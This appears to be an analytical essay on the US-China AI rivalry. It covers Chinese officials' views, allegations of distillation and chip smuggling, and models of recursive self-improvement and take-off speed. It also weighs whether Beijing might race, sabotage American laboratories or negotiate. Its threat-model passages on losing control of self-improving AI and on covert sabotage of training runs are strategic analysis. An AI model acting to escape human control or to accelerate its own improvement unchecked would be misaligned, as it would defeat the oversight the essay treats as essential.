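China's openness with its models is a second clue. *Risk and reward*, a July 2026 column in DT Next, suggests that America treats frontier models like nuclear weapons, while China treats them like nuclear energy, which it can share to win friends. The columnist had suspected that this openness was just a tactic, since a country with weaker models loses little by giving them away and can damage American profits. He became a little more confident that Beijing was sincere when Moonshot planned to let anyone download even Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier.

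This attitude shows signs of changing. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models that same month. In August, Z.AI delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities. If China restricts its best models, that will suggest officials have begun to see frontier AI as a source of power as well as useful products.

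### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi (2026) opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with a speech that fits the thesis well. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, called for its use in every industry, and praised AI Plus. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He didn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

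The speech is still weak evidence. Xi was addressing foreign guests the day after China launched an international AI organisation with 29 members, and a promise to share technology was more likely to attract them than a plan to dominate it. The comparison with steam doesn't necessarily imply a relaxed view of AI either, because countries that industrialised late, including China, suffered at the hands of those that had industrialised early.

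Xi also took AI's dangers seriously in the speech. He asked how people should live with machines that think, and said AI must always remain under human control. He added that the faster AI advances, the more quickly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI is just another technology like electricity, but they don't show that he expects superintelligence soon.

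At home, officials quote Xi in more competitive terms. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research institute, wrote in the Party journal Qiushi in May 2026 that Xi had chaired two Politburo study sessions on AI and regarded its development as a strategic question. Official sources also quote Xi calling for China to seize the initiative in global technological competition. That could mean reaching AGI first, but it could equally mean leading in robots, chips or technical standards.

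### Chen Yixin's "main battleground"

The most prominent evidence against the thesis came in September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in the official magazine China Cyberspace. Mint reported that he called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The Chinese wording quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* is slightly different, calling AI the main battleground of global technological competition and a new track for strategic rivalry between great powers.

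English versions vary in how warlike they sound. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of the article's opening, uses "main arena". *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), a report in the state-run China Daily, uses "a key area". Whichever translation is best, Chen clearly thinks China is competing. But in the same article he calls for an "application-oriented approach" to developing AI, which is what supporters of the different race thesis say Beijing wants.

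Chen lists six risks: political subversion, more dangerous cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopoly, social disruption and changes in warfare. A rival's superintelligence isn't among them. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) observes that Chen views AI mainly in terms of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

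Yet several of these risks grow with the American lead. UDN's *中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險* reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking had entered a new stage, in which AI finds flaws on an industrial scale and AI systems fight one another. He accused countries with an advantage in theory, model design and computing power of using national security as an excuse to hold others back. He also argued that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will control the battlefield.

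This weakens the thesis more than any Chinese statement about AGI could. Chen can fear a gap in hacking ability whether or not he believes in superintelligence, because the American models already exist. Chan himself seems to read the article this way. The Romanian report *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) cites him as saying that the article reflects a wider view that Beijing must move faster to use AI to find software flaws and defend itself. Beijing's push for Chinese companies to match Mythos suggests the same.

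Chen's job is to look for threats, and his article may not represent the whole government. But his ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service and would probably be involved in any covert operation against an American laboratory. Its fears could therefore matter more for predicting sabotage than the enthusiasm of the officials who run AI Plus.

### Who in China is racing

Much of the dispute over the thesis comes from treating China as a single actor. The Party leadership, the ministries, the armed forces and the companies have different jobs and don't all want the same thing from AI.

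The Party leadership sets the general direction. According to an essay in American Affairs, it is supporting several paths and has not committed to any one of them. Some Chinese researchers want to scale up language models, while others expect general intelligence to come from robots and vehicles that learn by acting in the physical world. The essay also gives new reasons to think that Party officials take superintelligence seriously, so older accounts of their scepticism may be out of date.

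Chinese agencies predictably disagree about AI. The industry ministry sets targets for factories, and the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". The internet regulator is more worried. In its 2025 safety framework, quoted by Mint, it warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. The warning shows that the idea of a sudden breakthrough is already familiar inside the Chinese state, which makes a quick change of policy easier to imagine. It isn't a forecast, because officials list many risks that they consider unlikely.

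There is less public evidence about the military. American intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The article argues that a lead of a few months means little on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Graylin cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude for operations against Iran. Chinese commanders may therefore care more about putting adequate models into drones and command systems than about matching the latest American release. Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because a better model can immediately find flaws that a weaker one misses.

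Several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to his account. In September 2025, Wu described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. The heads of Moonshot and Z.AI have said they mean to reach AGI by scaling up language models, and Z.AI is now working on systems that improve themselves.

Bold aims help companies in both China and the US recruit researchers and raise money, so we shouldn't take every statement literally. The companies also don't speak for the government. Graylin points out that Beijing knew little more than Washington did about DeepSeek's work before the company became famous, and that Chinese laboratories spend most of their effort competing with one another. But he accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

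The companies' ambitions make more copying likely even if Beijing itself is content with adoption, because a company can distil a model or rent chips abroad without any decision by Xi. The same isn't true of the other two predictions, sabotage and force, which only the state is likely to attempt. If Chinese leaders suddenly changed their minds about AGI, they would already have several capable laboratories working towards it. That might make them less desperate, since they could try to catch up before considering an attack.

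Supporters of the thesis are right that American technology companies benefit if Washington believes Beijing is racing for AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes these companies using fear of China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. But the race may exist even if they exaggerate it, and some of the evidence for it comes from Chinese officials and executives.

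### Why adoption still depends on good models

Even if Beijing cared only about adoption, it would need models good enough to adopt. The Foreign Policy article describes a company in Guangdong that uses data from smart cameras to train a quality-control model, saving more than $140,000 a year. Small specialised models like this can do their job even if they are far from the frontier.

Small differences in quality matter more in work with many steps. Suppose an AI agent must get 20 steps right to complete a task. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes the whole task about 82% of the time. At 95% a step, it completes the task only about 36% of the time. That difference can determine whether a company can leave the task to the agent or has to check everything it does. As China moves from cameras to agents, a frontier gap should therefore put it at a greater disadvantage.

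China can't rely on American models to avoid the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to comply with sudden American export restrictions. A government that wants AI in its hospitals, power stations and ministries would be reckless to depend on a supplier that might have to cut off access again. It needs good models it can run itself and enough chips to run them, so a strategy of adopting AI creates some of the same pressure to get chips as a race to AGI.

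Exports depend on quality too. If the gap became large, low prices might no longer be enough to attract developers abroad, and China would lose users along with its influence over technical standards.

Adoption also increases the damage that a stronger rival could do. Every factory and power grid that China connects to AI systems gives foreign intelligence services another target. If American models were much better than Chinese ones at finding security flaws, China could become more exposed as it automated more of its economy. This complicates the claim that China is running a different race, because successful adoption would give Beijing more reason to worry about an American lead in model capability.

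How much the lag matters depends on its length and the pace of progress. If a steelworks takes three years to reorganise around AI, starting with a model six months behind the best one makes little difference. A two-year lag would matter more, and so would a six-month lag if American models improved as much in those six months as they now do in several years. A government focused on adoption could therefore be comfortable with the present gap but find a much larger one intolerable.

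## How recursive self-improvement changes the stakes

Recursive self-improvement is the usual explanation for how American AI might suddenly accelerate. A lab's best model does part of the research for the next one by writing code, running experiments or proposing changes to training. The lab keeps the changes that work, so the next model is better at research and later improvements arrive sooner.

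Much of what companies call self-improvement is not recursive self-improvement. Wang Lingyi, in a November 2026 survey for the Chinese technology site Huxiu, excludes a model that gets a better answer by thinking for longer, because the model itself does not change. He also excludes AI that only improves other people's software. To count, a change has to last, and the improved system has to use it to improve itself further.

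### How a four-month lag becomes a year of progress

Suppose American and Chinese labs each make one month of progress every month, and the Chinese labs are four months behind. American models then become good enough at research to triple the American pace. Four months later, Chinese models reach the same threshold and the Chinese pace triples too.

In those four months, American laboratories make progress that would have taken 3 × 4 = 12 months at the old pace. The capability gap therefore grows from four months of old-pace progress to 12, or from just under 5 points to 14 at the recent pace of Epoch AI's index. The lag hasn't changed, because Chinese laboratories still reach every level exactly four months after American ones.

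After that, both sides move at the same speed and the gap stays at 12 months of progress at the old pace. Each row of the table changes one assumption and gives the gap in the same unit.

| Case | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides triple their pace, four months apart | 12 | 12 |
| The American method leaks after one month | 6 | 6 |
| The leader returns to the old pace after eight months | 12 | 4 |
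| The follower has chips for only double the old pace | 12 | 20 |
| A second threshold triples the pace again | 12 | 36 |

### What narrows the gap and what keeps it growing

In the second row, Chinese laboratories learn three months early how to triple their pace, which halves the final gap. American laboratories take this possibility seriously. When Anthropic let outsiders study its research this autumn, it removed much of the evidence from their report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the company's speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

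Copying a finished model could narrow the gap even more than learning how to build one, but copying by distillation requires access to the model's outputs. If American laboratories keep their best models for their own research, Chinese laboratories will have to steal those models or go without them.

The third row represents diminishing returns. The leader runs out of easy improvements first. The follower keeps improving at triple pace until it reaches the same difficulties, and by then the gap has shrunk to its original size. A burst of self-improvement could therefore frighten Beijing badly without creating a lasting advantage, and neither government would know at the time that the advantage was temporary.

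Compute limits can cap how much AI speeds up research. Suppose 30% of research time goes on experiments that cleverer AI cannot shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would be only about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3). Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, predicts that self-improving AI will cut innovation time from months to "literally seconds". That seems very unlikely if each new idea has to be tested by training a model for days or weeks.

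But a limit that slows the leader can slow the follower more. In the fourth row, the follower has fewer chips and can only double its pace, so each month the gap grows by another month of progress at the old pace, and the lag grows too. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's expectation that available compute will come to determine the pace of AI progress entirely. If so, the American advantage in chips would matter more than it does now, and export controls would look more threatening to Beijing.

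China can also apply self-improvement to its chip shortage. Researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute have built AscendGYM, a test that helps AI write better kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip, so better ones would get more work out of each processor. Clark, in *Import AI 482*, thinks AscendGYM will help China develop its own form of recursive self-improvement. However, American laboratories can also use AI to write better kernels for their chips.

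In the last row, a second threshold lies 12 months of old-pace progress beyond the first. The gap triples again, to 36, and the lag is still four months. If such thresholds kept coming at equal intervals, the leader would reach the second four months after the first, the third 4/3 of a month later, the fourth 4/9 of a month later, and so on. These times never add up to more than six months. In theory, the leader's progress would become infinite at six months, when the follower is only two months past the first threshold.

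No real process can keep accelerating like that for long, because chips, power and undiscovered ideas are all finite. But this arithmetic underlies the belief, described in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026), that the first country to achieve self-improvement would gain an unassailable lead. The arithmetic assumes that each improvement keeps making the next one quicker, which is a much stronger assumption than that the pace triples once.

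### Whether the loop exists yet

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* said that the company's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that a line of new code was worth as much as a line of old code. That is a big assumption, and he says that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

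According to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, Anthropic's September measurements showed that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is striking, but Anthropic was rating its own product, and its self-assessments have had problems. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it had a small sample and poorly framed questions, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

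METR published better evidence on 5 November, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It had interviewed staff and seen test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training and compute. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the company's progress in one year would have taken about two.

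METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in pace, to the use of AI, but called that estimate very uncertain. Researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and METR found only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several reasons for caution. METR put the true figure between 1.3 and three times the old pace after allowing for more kinds of error. The benchmarks cover easily checked tasks, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. METR treated informal polls, in which employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, as very weak evidence. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most useful, so readers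 have to trust its judgement more than they should have to.

Even so, the result seems to have surprised people who follow this closely. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times for the later Haiku 5.5.

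The pace of progress can double without starting a runaway loop. Let r be the further speed-up that each unit of speed-up produces. If r is below 1, an initial gain of 10% grows to a total of 10% / (1 − r), so an r of 0.5 gives a total gain of 20%. If r is 1 or more, the gain keeps growing without limit.

In September, before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, an initial 10% gain would grow to only 11% to 12.5%. METR's finding makes such a weak loop less plausible, but it doesn't show that r has reached 1. A large improvement in coding assistants could double the pace of research once and then have little further effect.

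AI progress can also speed up without recursive self-improvement, as it did when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of that acceleration on three of four measures.

The experiments in Huxiu's survey suggest that autonomous self-improvement is still narrow and expensive. A system called ELITE raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 60% to 85.6% by changing the software around its model, but not the model itself. Another method let a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own parameters. Over eight rounds, its score on unseen mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, but the same method either did not help smaller models or made them worse. In one analysis, checking whether a change had helped accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost. Wang concludes that no system yet completes the full self-improvement loop.

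On balance, AI is speeding up AI research in at least one leading American laboratory, though people still choose most of the research direction. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times. According to *2027*, the AI Futures Project now expects an AI that can match the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. It brought its forecast forward mainly because of METR's report, so the two assessments are not independent.

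The effect on the US-China gap depends on how soon Chinese laboratories get the same benefit. If every leading American laboratory sped up to 1.9 times the old pace and Chinese laboratories did the same six months later, a gap equal to six months of progress at the old pace would grow to 11.4 months. But METR studied one company, and Chinese laboratories may already be using AI in much the same way.

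### What changes for Beijing

Recursive self-improvement would leave Beijing less time to respond. In the worked example, the gap triples in four months, during which Chinese intelligence would have to notice the change, convince sceptical leaders and prepare a response. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which imagines a century of technological progress within a few years, warns that governments would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. US and Chinese officials who hold talks twice a year might meet only once between the first signs of a breakthrough and its military consequences.

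Beijing would also have more to lose. With a stable six-month lag, China still gets everything America has, but a self-sustaining loop could prevent it from ever catching up, which makes the commitment problem far more severe. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi explains that this might tempt a government to act early because it would not know what superintelligence could do, only that waiting might leave it unable to resist.

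Recursive self-improvement also increases the danger of losing control of AI. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that rare faults in today's models could compound as those models build their successors. This makes American success more frightening to Beijing, but it also makes it more dangerous for China to start its own self-improvement loop. A government worried only about American dominance would want to slow just the American laboratories, but one that took the warning seriously might have reason to slow China's as well.

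Much of this progress would be hidden from outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating* points out that one can still argue that the pace of progress hasn't changed much if Anthropic's unreleased models are left out. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes three internal models that finished training between July and October. This also helps explain why Epoch's index of released models has risen so steadily. Outsiders may therefore have measured a stable capability gap in 2026 while the real gap was widening.

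Chinese officials can read in METR's public report that an American laboratory is moving about twice as fast as before, and that the company has removed much of the explanation. A cautious analyst might wait for better evidence, but a frightened one could assume the worst about what was removed. Good espionage might calm or confirm such fears, but Anthropic itself has observed that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

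Finally, a self-improving laboratory may never give a rival a clear moment to act. Claude's share of research tasks went from under 1% to 26% in six months, and nothing in particular happens at 30% or 50%. A rival might have used the thresholds in American companies' safety policies as red lines, but they are hard to apply even from inside the companies. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) notes that Anthropic admits this about its own thresholds.

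One sign that AI has reached OpenAI's most serious threshold is that each new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as equivalent progress did in 2024. METR's figure of about two is well short of that fivefold speedup. Anthropic's policy uses the phrase "dramatic acceleration" for its threshold, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. Since specialists with internal data can disagree about this, Chinese intelligence officers are unlikely to agree on when to launch an operation.

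### Why the speed of a take-off matters

A take-off is the period in which self-improving AI goes from being a useful research assistant to giving its owner a decisive lead. A slow take-off and a very fast one may both lead to fewer attacks than one lasting months or years, for different reasons.

The earlier example of a declining state shows why a slow take-off is safer. Suppose America's chance of winning a war rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each period is a year and the cost of war is 1. The declining state prefers to fight if that chance will rise by more than about 0.07 in the coming year. If the take-off lasts 16 years, the chance rises by 0.025 a year, so the declining state waits. It also has time to catch up, protect its nuclear forces and negotiate. If the take-off lasts 18 months, the chance rises by about 0.27 in the first year, so it prefers to fight.

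A take-off lasting three weeks would bring an even larger shift, but the weaker state might not find out until it was over. If Beijing needed four months to get from the first convincing evidence to a damaging operation, it could act during an 18-month take-off but not during a three-week one. Once the leader has a decisive advantage, an attack may do nothing except provoke retaliation.

That fits Oscar Delaney's view that an acceleration lasting months or years is the most dangerous kind. But this reasoning relies on a simple model that nobody has tested with real governments. A very fast take-off would prevent an attack only if it came as a surprise, because a government that expected it might attack before it began. If Chinese agents already had access to an American laboratory's network, they would need days rather than months to attack. Even without an attack, the winner could lose control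 of its AI or use it to dominate everyone else.

If roughly right, METR's estimate and the 2027 forecasts suggest a take-off lasting months to years, the most worrying range. Diminishing returns could still reduce the danger by making it last longer. Ignorance or disbelief in Beijing would also reduce the danger, but there is less of both than there was a year ago.

### How Chinese officials and companies describe it

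On 16 November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports the warning as saying that AI could then develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

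There is disagreement about how far the article reflects the leadership's views. It may express the journal's view and not a change in policy. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence, which doesn't necessarily involve AI improving itself without limit. The article also doesn't call for AI development to slow down.

Qiushi published a very different view on the same day. The philosopher Zhou Guoping argued that AI is a machine built by people, not a new species, and saw no clear sign that it will become conscious. He doubts it can make revolutionary discoveries, and suggests that an AI in Galileo's time would have insisted that the sun went round the Earth. If he is right, AI could speed up ordinary research but not produce new theories, and a self-improvement loop might stall when it needed one. The Party's most important theory journal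 therefore hasn't settled on one answer, or its editors see no need to.

In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in the Party magazine Hongqi Wengao that AI is neither mysterious digital life nor an all-powerful black box. He warned that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgement. He also admitted that China still depended on others for high-end training chips, and that it struggled whenever the technology changed direction because it was used to following and refining other countries' inventions. He may doubt that AI will develop a mind of its own, but he clearly fears China being a follower when the technology shifts.

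Worries about superintelligence appeared in the official press before the Qiushi warning. In a January dialogue in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, the AI researcher Zeng Yi said that people must stop AI development from becoming an arms race. In a fuller text of the dialogue, he argued that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would require cooperation. He would rather slow down slightly and get the safety right. China Daily published an English version for foreign readers, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that his views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

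American warnings also reach Chinese readers. In September, a Global Times article, translated by Cowhig, relayed a report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. A few days later, the paper attacked Amodei's proposal to slow down. The state press can evidently take the danger seriously while distrusting the Americans who describe it.

Thorbecke observes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that a September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, doesn't mention human extinction. The omission is some evidence that self-improvement was not yet driving Chinese threat assessments, though one would also expect it if the ministry had plans it didn't want to reveal.

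Chinese companies talk about self-improvement much more openly, and usually as a goal. *Trump on superintelligence* reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chow reports that in March Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors to expect "self-evolution" to dominate AI for the coming year, and said there was already a practical path to it.

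A paper with the title "The Last AI Built by Humans" set out a roadmap in September. Its 35 Chinese authors include researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. They describe five levels, as The Rundown AI explains:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people have designed.
2. It finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what to learn next.
4. It decides how to adapt once people are using it.
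5. It redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. About three-quarters were at the first two levels, and 29 (5.9%) were at the fifth. The count reflects what researchers are attempting and doesn't show that 29 working systems can redesign how they improve. According to the roadmap, nobody has yet achieved sustained gains over successive generations of models. The researchers expect the fastest progress in coding, because tests show almost immediately whether a change works. Testing in robotics and medicine is slower and more expensive.

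The Chinese roadmap treats self-improvement as a milestone to reach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind list it as a danger in their safety policies, though they are also working towards it. Part of the contrast arises because a research roadmap and a company's risk policy have different purposes. The roadmap also lets people set goals, protect the tests and veto releases, even at its highest level.

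jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That would make self-improvement look like a way to build better products with fewer engineers, and an American lead in it like a commercial problem. He adds that such attitudes can change quickly.

### Racing, sabotage or negotiation

Knowing about recursive self-improvement could push Beijing in three directions, and each depends on a different set of beliefs.

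| Response | What Beijing would probably have to believe | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Race | China can start its own loop in time | The state gives scarce chips to automated AI research, and the best models stay inside laboratories |
| Sabotage | China cannot catch up, and Washington would exploit its lead | Intruders corrupt or delay training runs, where copying files would have served a follower better |
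| Negotiate | The loop endangers both countries, and each can check on the other | Beijing accepts limits on its own laboratories as well as American ones |

Chinese officials would need less persuading to race than to respond in other ways. Chinese companies are already working on self-improvement, and officials who think of AI as a tool can support that work without believing in an intelligence explosion. More talk of self-improvement in China is therefore weak evidence that its leaders are afraid. It would be much stronger evidence if Beijing concentrated chips in one or two laboratories and left fewer for the factories and services favoured by AI Plus.

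Before resorting to sabotage, China's leaders would have to believe that American AI was close to runaway self-improvement, that China couldn't start its own loop soon enough, and that a delay would help. The chip shortage makes the second belief plausible. But a laboratory that saves copies of its models can recover from an attack, and a self-improving one might recover quickly. If American laboratories were working at three times their old pace and lost a month, they would need half a month to reach the point where the old pace would have taken them, provided the work in progress survived. To hold back a fast loop, China would have to destroy chips or repeat the sabotage, and either would be harder to hide.

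The Qiushi warning could support both action against the United States and restraint at home. If an intelligence explosion threatens humanity, Beijing has a reason to stop an American one even if China is not behind, but it has the same reason to restrain Z.AI. If Beijing cited the danger only when discussing American laboratories, it would appear to be seeking an excuse, or at least an advantage.

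The US and China have moved somewhat towards negotiation. In September, they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little.

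As far as is known, neither agreement covers AI that improves itself, and Trump has shown little interest in one that would. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The news agency Interfax-Ukraine reports that in Shenzhen he also rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI.

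World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, reports that the law professor Henry Gao reads Chen's essay as a signal that Beijing won't trade political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. That would make inspections difficult. Goldstein suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely a way to blunt the American lead. Even if he is right, an agreement that slowed both countries could still be useful, because it would reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

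Beijing's offers need careful reading for the same reason. A country that is behind gains from almost any slowdown that binds the leading country, so it can call for one without giving anything up. Limits on its own companies would involve a sacrifice, so they would be more informative. Z.AI has said it wants its next model to train itself, and how Chinese regulators treat that plan could reveal more about Beijing's fears than another speech on human control.

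## What China has done while behind

China has trailed at the AI frontier since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so there are nearly four years of evidence about how it behaves when behind.

### Building faster

At the start of 2024, many Chinese companies were so far behind in generative AI that they relied on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Hindustan Times' *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* (2025), which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how Beijing began pressing technology executives that spring. A leading AI company got calls from ten government agencies in one month, all urging it to work on Chinese models.

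The government also made AI development easier. Companies once had to prepare up to 70,000 questions to show that a model gave acceptable answers, but regulators simplified the process after executives lobbied them. More than a dozen local governments offered researchers cheap computing power. Relaxing checks to catch up is a mild form of race pressure, though these checks were partly political censorship.

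It is hard to say how much of this push was a reaction to the gap. American models were improving quickly, but the Biden administration had also tightened its chip controls in late 2023, which helped convince Chinese officials that developers needed more support. The push may have achieved little. DeepSeek, whose R1 model did the most to restore Chinese confidence, got most of its money from its founder's hedge fund.

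Chip self-reliance is more clearly a response to American export controls. Huawei is now the main Chinese supplier of equipment for training advanced AI, and The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* attributes Huawei's large share of a $50 billion market directly to those controls. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company still can't meet domestic demand. Beijing also wants to link hundreds of data centres into a shared pool by 2028, which would make better use of the chips China already has.

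### Copying models and buying restricted chips

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

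The companies allegedly evaded regional restrictions through resellers called transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that they spread their requests over pools of premium accounts to stay under usage limits. The acting director of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said such campaigns "threaten to close the gap" with American companies.

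The agencies think this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is much weaker than saying Beijing ordered it, so the advisory is mainly evidence about companies.

Some of its details also call for caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot had time to use such data late in training but hardly enough to build the whole model from it.

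China's Ministry of Commerce had made a similar point in July. According to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), it said Washington was ignoring how close together leading Chinese and American models had appeared.

The ministry answered the September advisory the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique, and said some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. The fuller statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also objects to "overly broad geographic restrictions" in American companies' user agreements. This objection suggests that some Chinese companies had run into those restrictions, though the ministry does not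 admit that any company broke them.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations are still contested. But she thinks they already matter strategically, because Washington has focused on controlling chips and is only now discovering that the outputs of American models can transfer technology too.

The evidence about smuggled chips implicates the Chinese state more directly. Some of the data centres that local governments opened to researchers contained restricted American chips. People familiar with the purchases told The Wall Street Journal that Chinese authorities had bought the chips from resellers who got them through underground channels. The sources are anonymous, and local officials may have acted without instructions from Beijing. American rules, by contrast, left a large loophole for renting chips abroad until November 2026, and after the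 2023 controls China's internet regulator made it easier for companies to use it.

### Minerals, blacklists and refused chips

China's strongest economic weapon is its hold on minerals that other countries need for electronics. In autumn 2025 it moved to tighten its rare earth export rules. Infostart's *Donald Trump méltatja a kínai alkut, ami szakértők szerint csak tűzszünet* (2025), a Hungarian report, describes this as a response to export restrictions Washington had introduced in late September. Trump and Xi then agreed to suspend both sets of measures for a year, in a deal that also covered soybeans, fentanyl and tariffs. AI was only one of several subjects in the dispute.

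A similar but smaller exchange took place in June 2026, when the Pentagon added Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and other Chinese firms to a list of companies that it says support China's military. Beijing responded by placing export controls on two American rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

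On 16 November, Washington acted against renting chips abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that it now requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. An obvious option was to resume China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month.

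China had good reasons to wait, however. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that new rare-earth controls would destroy the trade truce, and that Beijing needs to negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team instead. The truce runs until 10 January 2027.

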